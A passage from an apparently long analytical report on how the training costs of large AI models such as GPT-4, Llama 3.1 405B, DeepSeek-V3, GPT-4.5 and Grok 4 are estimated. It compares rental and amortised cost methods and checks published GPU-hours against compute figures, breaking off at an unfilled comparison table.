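Those dates apply to amortised cost. If rental cost grew by 2.6 times a year from GPT-4's $78 million, the first $1 billion run would come in about November 2025, and starting from Gemini Ultra's $191 million gives roughly the same date. Cottier and colleagues also note that rental prices point to an earlier date than 2027. Rental cost is the measure closest to Cotra's, and on that measure the trend up to 2023 reaches $1 billion in the same year as the 2020 projection. The study's 2027 date is not evidence that the projection was two years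 too early, because it is based on amortised cost.

In both versions, the growth rate describes the ten largest models of each period, but the starting point is the single most expensive model, which may be above the trend by chance or error. Extrapolating from such a point will tend to give dates that are too early. The growth in cost among the record-holders themselves is somewhat reassuring. DeepMind's Go-playing AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive model of 2017, had an amortised cost of about $600,000, and going from there to $40 million in five years requires growth of 2.3 times a year.

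### From the final run to the whole project

Cottier and colleagues estimated the development costs of four models, GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47% to 67% of the total, staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. Each range covers all four models, so the low figures don't all come from the same model, and neither do the high ones. The estimates exclude the costs of acquiring training data and of the data centre buildings.

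The staff figures are the least certain. The team counted the people named in each model's technical report and guessed how much of their time the project took, usually about a fifth. They valued a full-time year at around $330,000, including equity. GPT-4's report lists 284 contributors and Gemini's lists 941, which helps explain why Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share of cost, at 49%. The team suspected this was too high, even after assuming that 428 of the Gemini contributors had spent only about 1% of their time on the project. Without equity, the staff share is a third or less for every model.

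For GPT-4, the hardware for the whole project comes to about $90 million. If that was between 47% and 67% of the total, the development cost was roughly $135 million to $190 million. Altman's remark most naturally refers to this total, because a chief executive asked what a model cost would probably think of the whole project. But he could also have meant the rental cost of the final run, since it would take little to bring that to $100 million.

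*Report on Frontier Model Training* puts the total much higher, at half a billion dollars. Its main evidence is a leak that OpenAI spent over $400 million on computation and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. It also cites Anthropic, which reportedly told investors that its next model would cost $1 billion and use about as much computation as GPT-4. Both figures cover what a company spent or wanted to raise, and some of that money would have gone to other models and to serving customers. Half a billion dollars is therefore better read as an upper limit on GPT-4's development cost than as an estimate of it, and it is of very little use for estimating the cost of the final run.

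### Later revisions

Neither group has significantly changed its figures for these two models. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition rounds them to $79 million and $192 million, a difference of less than 1%. The team did revisit its data for that edition, because it made larger changes to other estimates, cutting the original 2017 Transformer from about $930 to $670 and Meta's Llama 2 from $3.9 million to about $3 million.

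Cottier and colleagues revised their paper in February 2025. The new version covers 41 models instead of 45. Its estimate of the growth rate is still 2.4, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and it places the first $1 billion run at the start of 2027. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra remain $40 million and $30 million. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems*, a widely used copy of the estimates in 2023 dollars, dates from June 2024. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) still uses a training time of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, the figure from the 2023 leak.

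The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has no section on training costs. The report notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how long they trained several of their largest models, an input the rental method needs.

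## 2024: Llama 3 405B and the models whose GPU-hours were published

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of its Llama 3 models. Meta's data sheet for the model gives the training time as 30.84 million H100-hours. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 comes from a leak and the one for Gemini Ultra from outside estimates, so Llama 3.1 405B is much better documented than either. It was also close to the record for training compute, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with an estimated 2.15 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra.

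An estimator who has the hours needs only a price:

30.84 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $61.7 million

This is the cost of renting the GPUs for the final run. It ranges from $46 million to $93 million at the prices Denain and Wu consider plausible for large customers, $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

The data sheet also lists 1.46 million GPU-hours for the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 7.0 million for the middle one, for a total of 39.3 million across all three. At $2 an hour, the whole family cost about $79 million. A cost figure for "Llama 3.1" can therefore be more than a quarter higher if it covers all three models rather than only the largest.

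### Checking the hours

Meta also published the model's design, so the hours can be compared with the arithmetic. The model has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

H100s running at their 16-bit peak speed for 30.84 million GPU-hours could have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations, so the run's utilisation was about 35%.

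The 35% utilisation calculated from the GPU-hours is slightly below the 38% to 43% that Meta's engineers measured during training. Interruptions explain the difference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, 419 of them unexpected. The team traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because all the chips work in step, one broken GPU can stop the entire job. The engineers still kept productive training above 90% of the elapsed time. Multiplying their measured utilisation by 90% gives 34% to 39%, which is consistent with the 35%.

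The length of the run is also consistent with the published GPU-hours. Stanford HAI puts the run at about 90 days, which implies an average of 14,300 chips. That average falls between the 8,192 chips Meta used for part of the run and the 16,384 it used for the rest.

At the measured speeds and 90% productive time, pretraining alone would have taken about 27 million to 31 million GPU-hours, so little of the published count can have gone to anything else. Meta's team trained many small models to choose the final model's size and data mix, but each of the runs used to set the size took at most 10^22 FLOP, or less than 0.03% of the final run. A hundred of them would have added less than 3%. The team also generated most of the post-training data with earlier versions of the model, typically producing 10 to 30 answers to a question and keeping the best. The data sheet has no separate entry for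 that work.

### Why published costs range from $50 million to $170 million

Stanford HAI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million to train. A table of amortised costs from Epoch AI, which also supplied the data for Stanford's estimate, gives $50 million in 2023 dollars. The work is the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the price of an hour:

| Basis | Price per GPU-hour | Cost |
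|---|---|---|
| Rental, low end for large customers | $1.50 | $46 million |
| Epoch AI, amortised | about $1.60 (implied) | $50 million |
| Rental at $2 | $2.00 | $62 million |
| Rental, high end for large customers | $3.00 | $93 million |
| Stanford HAI, cloud rental | about $5.50 (implied) | $170 million |

Stanford HAI bases its estimate on cloud rental prices but doesn't publish the hourly rate. If the estimators multiplied 16,384 chips by 90 days instead of using Meta's count, they got 35.4 million GPU-hours, and the implied price would be $4.80 an hour, still more than twice $2.

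The method accounts for much of this. By the rule that Cottier and colleagues applied to GPT-4, the price for Llama 3.1 would date from about February 2024. Even with a discount for a long commitment, it is what a cloud company charged the public at that time, whereas Meta trained the model on its own production cluster.

Epoch AI instead calculates its figure from the value of the hardware. Electricity probably accounts for about $3 million of the $50 million. This assumes that power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and that each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts, the figure Epoch AI uses for a later H100 cluster. The other $47 million is the value the hardware lost during the run, or $1.52 per GPU-hour. At the standard depreciation rate, that implies each H100 was worth about $41,000 when the run began, including its share of servers and network. Epoch AI rounds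 the total to one significant digit, so the value it used could be between about $37,000 and $46,000.

Renting an H100 for a year at $5.50 an hour costs about $48,000, more than buying one outright would cost on these assumptions. A company planning to use its chips for several years would not pay that rate the whole time. The $170 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what an outsider would have paid a large cloud company in early 2024, but it is too high for Meta's own cost. For GPT-4, the rental estimate was twice the amortised one, while here it is 3.4 times as high. Applying the usual factor of two to the $170 million would give an amortised cost of $85 million, well above the $50 million estimated from hardware prices.

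### DeepSeek-V3 as a test of the method

DeepSeek, the company behind R1, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It was never a record-size run, since it took less than a tenth of the computation of Llama 3.1 405B. But the company published the hours for each stage together with the price it had assumed, which makes the run a good test of the method. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives these figures:

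| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 NVIDIA designed for export to China. It has the same peak speed but, as Denain and Wu note, less memory and network bandwidth. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the $5.576 million is what the same GPU-hours would have cost to rent at $2 each, not what DeepSeek paid.

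DeepSeek's cluster took 3.7 days to process a trillion tokens. At that rate, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 55 days, or 2.7 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* does the same calculation and gets $5.3 million. This confirms DeepSeek's multiplication but does not confirm the inputs, because Epoch AI used DeepSeek's own figures.

Working from the design provides a better test. DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model, as GPT-4 reportedly was, with 671 billion parameters in total but just 37 billion in use for any one token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data that compares the computation behind many open models, follows the standard practice of counting only these active parameters:

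6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give an estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. To do that much computation in 2.66 million GPU-hours, the chips would have had to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak speed. Published GPU-hours can therefore reveal errors in FLOP estimates that might otherwise look plausible.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tests its general formulas on the same model. They give about 2.5 million GPU-hours and a cost of $2.9 million, compared with DeepSeek's 2.8 million hours and $5.6 million. The hours differ by about 10%, but the costs differ by almost a factor of two because the formulas use a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. Even for a run this well documented, the cost estimate depends far more on the choice of price than on the remaining uncertainty about the hours.

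DeepSeek could still have understated its hours without failing these tests. The published pretraining count implies a utilisation of 35% of the 16-bit peak. If the true count were twice as high, utilisation would be about 17%, which is poor but within the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining on H800s. The design only rules out a count much lower than the one DeepSeek reported. Still, the reported speed is not suspicious, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with faster 8-bit numbers.

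DeepSeek-V3's low cost came from the design of the model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses 405 billion. That ratio of 10.9 explains why, as the software developer Simon Willison observed, Llama used 11 times as many GPU-hours for a similar amount of text despite having fewer parameters in total. DeepSeek didn't get more work out of each chip, since both training runs achieved about 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. Without 8-bit arithmetic and careful networking, though, its restricted chips might have fallen behind Meta's.

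### The $5.6 million figure in January 2025

DeepSeek stated directly below its cost table that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The figure also leaves out staff pay and the cost of buying the cluster. The cluster's 2,048 chips would have cost about $82 million at the price assumed earlier for H100s, which was $40,000 per chip including its share of servers and network.

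The figure covers a narrow range of work. It counts only 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training, which is less than two and a half hours of work for the whole cluster. The researchers taught DeepSeek-V3 to reason better by training it on material from an early model in the R1 series. The count can hardly include training that R1 model, and it probably doesn't include generating the material.

At first, mainly specialists noticed the number. Willison concluded that a frontier-class model could now be trained for less than $6 million, which is fair if "train" means only the final run's computation. DeepSeek then released R1 in January 2025, and technology shares fell sharply. According to Doubleword, a company that sells AI software, investors had begun to examine the V3 paper about a week after the release and were alarmed by the 2.788 million GPU-hours, which looked tiny next to the $100 million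 that OpenAI had reportedly spent on GPT-4.

That comparison was wrong in two ways. First, it treated the cost of a final training run as the cost of a whole project. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* calls this an apples-to-oranges comparison and points out that nobody outside the American companies knew what their chief executives had included in their figures. Second, the comparison attached the number to the wrong model. R1 was made by putting DeepSeek-V3 through a long stage of reinforcement learning, whose cost is not in the V3 table. Epoch AI noted at the time that public discussion often confused the two phases.

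Some of the corrections created new confusion. Stanford HAI mentions reports that disputed the stated cost on the grounds that salaries, research and capital spending would make it much higher, and cites a CNBC story from 31 January 2025 about hardware spending of up to $500 million. Those items belong in a company's budget, but the stated cost is for renting the hardware for two months, so the purchase price doesn't contradict it.

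Even when all three models are compared on rental cost, DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million is only about a fourteenth of the AI Index's $78 million for GPT-4 and an eleventh of Llama 3.1 405B's $62 million. If DeepSeek's whole project used 1.2 to 4 times the computation of the final run, the range that Cottier and colleagues estimate from other models, its computing would have cost about $7 million to $22 million, excluding staff. That range may be too low for a company that was testing a new architecture and a new number format, and there is no public record of DeepSeek's experiments to check it against.

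Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* treats the GPU-hours as a measure of how efficiently a company uses its infrastructure, which is a better use of the figure than investors made of it. A competitor could use the GPU-hours to estimate roughly what it would cost to repeat the run with a known training recipe, but could learn very little from them about the cost of developing that recipe.

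### What open-weight developers disclose

Open-weight developers let anyone download their models' parameters. They tend to publish more about training than other companies do, but few go as far as DeepSeek did with V3. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering whether to train their own models, compares what developers have disclosed. The table below draws on it and adds a cost at $2 an hour where the hours allow one:

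| Model | Hours disclosed | Missing | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters (OpenAI) | 2.1 million H100-hours | number of chips, amount of data | $4.2 million |
| Apertus-70B (Swiss public institutions) | about 6 million H200-hours | dollar cost | $12 million |
| MiniMax-M1 (MiniMax) | 258,048 H800-hours, reinforcement learning only | hours for pretraining | $0.5 million for that stage |
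| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | none, only the number of chips (2,016 H800s) | duration, amount of data | not possible |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B (AI Singapore) | 76,160 H100- and H200-hours | training of the original Llama model | $0.15 million for the adaptation |

Apertus is the easiest to check. It has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 6 million GPU-hours imply a utilisation of about 30%, which is ordinary but somewhat lower than Meta achieved.

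The gpt-oss figure allows a cost estimate but not a FLOP estimate. At 35% utilisation, 2.1 million hours would yield 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, so pretraining would have needed about 87 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The most training data *ÜberWeb* lists for any open model it compares is 36 trillion tokens, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Either OpenAI's chips ran at much lower utilisation, or a large part of the hours went to reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, or both. The $4.2 million estimate holds in any of these cases, because the rental price of a chip doesn't depend on its utilisation.

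The published cost of MiniMax-M1, like that of DeepSeek-V3, can be mistaken for the full cost of the model. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that the reinforcement learning stage took three weeks on 512 chips and cost $0.53 million, or about $2.05 per chip-hour. Before that stage, the company had pretrained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 46 billion active parameters, this required about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At 15% to 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost between $3.3 million and $7.8 million, or 6 to 15 times as much as the reinforcement learning stage. This estimate excludes the cost of originally training the existing model.

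Reinforcement learning is nevertheless the stage for which outsiders most need disclosures like this one. MiniMax's three weeks of it used about 50 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3's entire post-training, so an estimate based on V3 would be far too low for a reasoning model.

Models built on other models can look even cheaper to train. Adapting Llama for Southeast Asian languages to make Llama-SEA-LION took 76,160 GPU-hours, about 1% of the 7.0 million that Meta reports for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A government could use the 76,160 figure to budget for adapting a free model, but not for training its own.

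None of the entries includes the cost of abandoned runs, experiments or generating synthetic data. Abandoned work within the main run was probably small for the two best-documented models. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of V3, and Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B needed no intervention to keep its training stable. But neither model's published GPU-hours would include a run abandoned before the official one began.

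Cost estimates are much less certain when a developer publishes no GPU-hours. For Hailuo 02, a video model from MiniMax, Denain and Wu had to estimate both the amount of computation and its price, and their 90% interval for the cost of the final run is $5 million to $51 million.

### What GPU-hours add to a FLOP count

Because Meta published the GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, the high end of the run's estimated cost is only twice the low end, and the whole range comes from the assumed price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. If Meta had published only the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the hours would also have to be estimated. At the 30% to 50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs, the estimate would be between 21 million and 36 million GPU-hours. The cost would then be between $32 million and $107 million, a range of more than a factor of three.

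DeepSeek-V3 shows how a seemingly careful estimate based on FLOP can be wrong. An analyst who knew that the model was trained with 8-bit numbers might have assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their 8-bit peak and calculated 1.3 million GPU-hours for pretraining. DeepSeek reported twice that, so the analyst's cost estimate would also have been too low by half. The FLOP count also leaves out the time that chips sit idle after a breakdown, which the developer still pays for.

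GPU-hours are a worse measure of a run's size than FLOP because GPUs differ in speed. An H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100, so Llama 3 405B's 30.84 million H100-hours can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 57 million A100-hours.

### Closed frontier models

The companies with the largest runs mostly publish neither number. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold the parameter count and training data size for several of their largest recent models. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the FLOP from the design either. OpenAI published GPU-hours for gpt-oss, a small model that it gave away, but not for the models it sells.

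The open-weight figures can't fill this gap, because apart from Llama 3.1 405B they describe much smaller runs. Estimators can still use the rate of work these figures imply. About 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour is realistic for pretraining on thousands of chips, since two companies achieved it with very different models. But estimators also need the closed model's total FLOP or GPU-hours, and they have to guess how much of the work was reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, Epoch AI assumed a narrow range of rental prices, $1.90 to $2.20 per GPU-hour, but had to infer the 246 million GPU-hours from public statements it describes as often vague.

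The method is at least useful for checking what executives say about costs. Stanford HAI notes that in July 2024, the month Llama 3.1 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that training runs costing around $1 billion were already under way. At $2 an hour, $1 billion pays for 500 million H100-hours, 16 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size xAI had only just reached, would take almost seven months to supply them. At the $5.50 an hour implied by Stanford HAI's estimate for Llama, using the same cluster would cost $1 billion in about 11 weeks. Amodei's statement is therefore easier to believe if he was using public cloud prices or counting more than the final run.

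## Late 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 approach half a billion dollars

When Amodei made that remark, OpenAI was probably training GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. GPT-4.5 and two models from Elon Musk's company xAI, Grok 3 and Grok 4, seem to be the first whose final training runs cost several hundred million dollars each. The best estimates are about $400 million each for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and $490 million for Grok 4. Neither company has published a cost, and outsiders know the GPU-hours far less precisely than they do for Llama 3.1 405B.

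### GPT-4.5: chips, days and a price

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 while working out where OpenAI's 2024 computing budget went. Its analysts had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the FLOP, so they multiplied the number of chips by the days and the hourly price. For each input they gave a low value, with a 10% chance that the truth is lower, and a high value, with a 10% chance that it is higher:

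| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| GPU-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Rental cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The middle column uses geometric means of the inputs. Simple averages would give 214 million GPU-hours and $480 million, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "roughly $400 million."

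The two extremes are very unlikely, because all three inputs would have to be off in the same direction. If the errors are independent and log-normal (symmetrical when measured in multiples), there is an 80% chance that the cost was between about $205 million and $750 million. Amodei's $1 billion is outside that range, though GPT-4.5 could have cost that much if the cluster was large, the run was long and the price was high.

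The choice of price matters less here than it did for Meta, which owned its chips. OpenAI owned very little hardware in 2024 and rented from cloud companies, so a rental estimate measures the kind of bill it paid, although its rate from Microsoft is unpublished.

The number of chips is the least certain input. The range is based on a third party's estimate and on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. But according to a set of notes titled *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough computing power, so OpenAI had to train across several. If some of those clusters were outside Goodyear, counting only the chips there would give too low a number.

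The run probably lasted from May to September 2024, so it should be compared with Cotra's forecast for 2024, even though the model came out in 2025.

### The press figure for Orion

The Wall Street Journal had already reported a similar sum in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), an article on OpenAI's troubled attempt to build GPT-5, code-named Orion. Techzine's summary of the article puts the cost of a six-month training run at about half a billion dollars for computing alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5 was probably one of the attempts at GPT-5, so the two estimates are very likely about the same project.

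At $2 an hour, half a billion dollars pays for 250 million GPU-hours, or about 57,000 H100s for six months. That number of GPUs is well within Epoch AI's range for the cluster, though six months is longer than its high estimate for the training time. The newspaper's figure came from public and private estimates of various parts of the training, some of which Epoch AI's analysts may also have used. It makes a cost of $50 million or $5 billion hard to believe, but it is too imprecise to show whether the run cost $300 million or $600 million.

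OpenAI had also made at least two large training runs for Orion by then, only one of which can count as the final run. If both were six-month runs, their computing cost about $1 billion in total.

Denain and Wu estimate that all of OpenAI's final training runs in that period cost about $500 million, a tenth of the company's spending on computing for research and development. GPT-4.5 would account for roughly four-fifths of that, and GPT-4o, the video model Sora and various smaller models for the rest. The $500 million includes the same GPT-4.5 estimate, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

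Epoch AI's essay on GPT-5 uses a lower figure, $200 million, for pretraining GPT-4.5 in an example about the value of post-training. A footnote to the same sentence puts the model's cost slightly below Grok 4's roughly $500 million. The footnote agrees better with the cluster-based estimate, and the $200 million looks like a round number chosen for the example.

### A sixfold revision in GPT-4.5's size

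Estimates of GPT-4.5's training computation have changed much more than estimates of its cost. Epoch AI at first inferred a figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's test scores. For each test, it fitted a curve relating scores to training computation, using models whose computation was known, and then found the computation that matched GPT-4.5's scores. When Epoch tried this method on such models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

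*Power & grid demand*, a data-centre dashboard that reproduces a later version of Epoch AI's ranking, lists GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP (10^26.6), six times the first figure. If the later number is right, GPT-4.5 scored like a much smaller model, which fits the newspaper's account that the project disappointed its makers. At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, the first figure would imply a cost of only about $100 million.

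The later figure suggests a cost above $400 million. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 4 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 280 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for 117 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $560 million. This is possible within Epoch AI's ranges, but only with a cluster at the top of the range. Training partly in 8-bit would take fewer GPU-hours.

### Grok 2 and Grok 3

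xAI's costs rose from a much lower base. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index estimates that Grok 2, from August 2024, cost $107 million to train, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI puts the model at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, based on xAI's hardware, the training time and statements by the company and Musk. At 35% utilisation that is 24 million GPU-hours, so the $107 million implies a price of about $4.40 per hour. As with the same index's $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, this is close to a public cloud price. At $2 an hour, Grok 2 cost about $48 million.

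For Grok 3, xAI offered multiples instead of numbers, and they don't all have the same baseline:

- Musk wrote that pretraining had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*.
- xAI researchers said 10 to 15 times Grok 2 at the launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).
- xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the official announcement, claims ten times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models", without naming them.

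Ten to fifteen times Grok 2's training compute is 3.0 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI first used 4.6 × 10^26 and later, in the dashboard ranking, 3.2 × 10^26.

The lower figure for Grok 3's training compute fits the reported GPU-hours better. R&D World reports that Grok 3 took around 200 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on the 100,000 H100s of xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis. At 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, utilisation would have been 44%, just above what Meta measured for Llama 3. At 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have been 65%, which is hard to believe for a 16-bit run of this size.

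200 million GPU-hours cost $400 million at $2 an hour, or $300 million to $600 million at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The count may be incomplete, because xAI said at the launch that its new reasoning models were still in training. It may also include experiments, in which case the final run cost less.

Epoch AI calls Grok 3 the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 came out a few days before GPT-4.5, but OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4.5 months earlier. By date of completion, GPT-4.5 very likely passed that mark first.

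### Two routes to $490 million for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and calculates the cost in two ways.

The first is rental, at an assumed $1.90 to $2.20 per GPU-hour (a 90% interval). The median cost is $490 million, and the ends of the price range give $467 million and $541 million. Denain and Wu's wider range of $1.50 to $3 would give $370 million to $740 million.

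The second, which suits a company that trains on its own cluster, adds the wear on the hardware to the cost of electricity. To estimate electricity use, the analysts start with an H100's maximum draw of 700 watts. They multiply it by 2.03 for servers and network equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because chips rarely draw their maximum. Each GPU-hour then uses nearly 1.3 kilowatt-hours, and the run uses about 310 gigawatt-hours. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs between $25 million and $62 million.

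For the hardware, they estimate a chip's useful life from how fast newer chips improve, and charge the run for the share of that life it uses. The total is again $490 million. Subtracting about $40 million for electricity leaves $450 million for the chips, or $1.83 per GPU-hour. At that rate, an H100 would be paid off in about two and a half years, assuming as before that it costs $40,000 with its share of servers and network.

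A longer working life would lower the estimate. SemiAnalysis reports that customers have renewed H100 contracts at their original price, which suggests that the chips stay valuable for more than two and a half years. Spreading the purchase price over four years would reduce the total to about $320 million.

Electricity use hardly affects the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts the training emissions at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide, less than half of Epoch AI's 154,000 tons. Even if lower power use explained the whole difference, the cost would fall by only about $20 million.

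For older models, rental estimates were on average twice as high as amortised ones. The two agree for Grok 4 partly because Epoch AI used a price near $2 per H100-hour instead of a cloud company's public rate. Their agreement is some evidence that $2 is a reasonable price, but it doesn't support the number of hours, because both methods multiply by the same 246 million. If the true count were 400 million, the two estimates would still agree, at about $800 million.

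### How many hours did Grok 4 take?

Epoch AI based the 246 million figure on what it knew of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI scaled that training up. The assumption depends on company statements that can be read in several ways.

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes using its 200,000-GPU cluster for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with over ten times more compute than before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, takes the tenfold increase to be in reinforcement learning alone, compared with Grok 3. That says little about the total unless one knows how much reinforcement learning Grok 3 received. Musk went further and said that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", according to R&D World.

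These statements lead to very different costs:

| Reading | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 246 million | $490 million |
| Pretraining as long as Grok 3's reported 200 million GPU-hours, and as much again for reinforcement learning | 400 million | $800 million |
| 100 times Grok 2's FLOP, at 35% utilisation | 2.4 billion | $4.8 billion |

The last reading is impossible, because that much training would have occupied 200,000 H100s for about 500 days, and xAI released Grok 4 only 140 days after announcing Grok 3. Musk may also have been counting efficiency gains, since xAI reported that its training used compute six times as efficiently as before.

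The $800 million reading is harder to dismiss. If Grok 4 started from Grok 3's pretraining, the additional 200 million GPU-hours would have taken the full cluster about six weeks. On the same assumption, Epoch AI's total leaves only 46 million GPU-hours for everything after Grok 3's pretraining. That is hard to reconcile with "pretraining scale" if xAI meant GPU time.

### The FLOP count doesn't fit the hours

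A second estimate from the same organisation makes it possible to test the 246 million. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and describes it as the largest known training run. At their 16-bit peak speed, H100s running for 246 million GPU-hours could perform 8.8 × 10^26 operations, so:

5 × 10^26 ÷ 8.8 × 10^26 ≈ 57% utilisation

Utilisation of 57% is above the usual 30% to 50% for large runs, and reinforcement learning makes it even less plausible. If reinforcement learning took a fifth of the GPU-hours at 10% utilisation, the chips would have had to reach 69% during the rest to average 57%.

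There are three ways to resolve the mismatch, and they have different consequences for the cost.

xAI may have used 8-bit numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with these, which would bring utilisation down to an ordinary 29%. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, makes no adjustment for number format, so the FLOP figure is compatible with this. The $490 million would stand. But xAI hasn't said which number format it used.

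The FLOP count may be too high. At 35% utilisation, 246 million GPU-hours yield 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about the same as the later estimate for Grok 3. The cost would again stay the same. An error of this size would be unsurprising, since even estimates with the most confident label in Epoch AI's database may be off by a factor of three in either direction.

Alternatively, the GPU-hour estimate may be too low. At 35% to 40% utilisation, 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 350 million to 400 million GPU-hours, which would cost $700 million to $800 million at $2 an hour. This is close to the total for a run that spends equal time on pretraining and reinforcement learning.

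The $490 million figure is still the best estimate because it is the only one built from a full set of stated assumptions. But its GPU-hour count is more likely to be too low than too high, and a cost of $800 million would not be surprising. Even at 400 million GPU-hours, each hour would have to cost about $3 for the run to reach the 2020 projection for 2025.

### GPT-5 breaks the sequence

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month after Grok 4. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. At 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a training run of that size would have cost about $1.6 billion.

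Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The ranking reproduced in *Power & grid demand* lists it at 10^25.8 FLOP, or 6.3 × 10^25, about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute. A run of that size would cost about $100 million at pretraining utilisation. If half of the FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, it would cost nearer $230 million, still well below the estimate for GPT-4.5.

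The saving came from post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of new post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies from test to test.

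This explains why a cheaper run could produce a better model, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that post-training a larger model requires more experiments and more suitable data, and that OpenAI was short of time. Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which from OpenAI's point of view was "a big disaster". This explanation is plausible, but it comes from outside OpenAI, which hasn't explained its decision.

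At a common price of $2 an hour, the five models compare as follows:

| Model | Released | FLOP | GPU-hours | Basis for the hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
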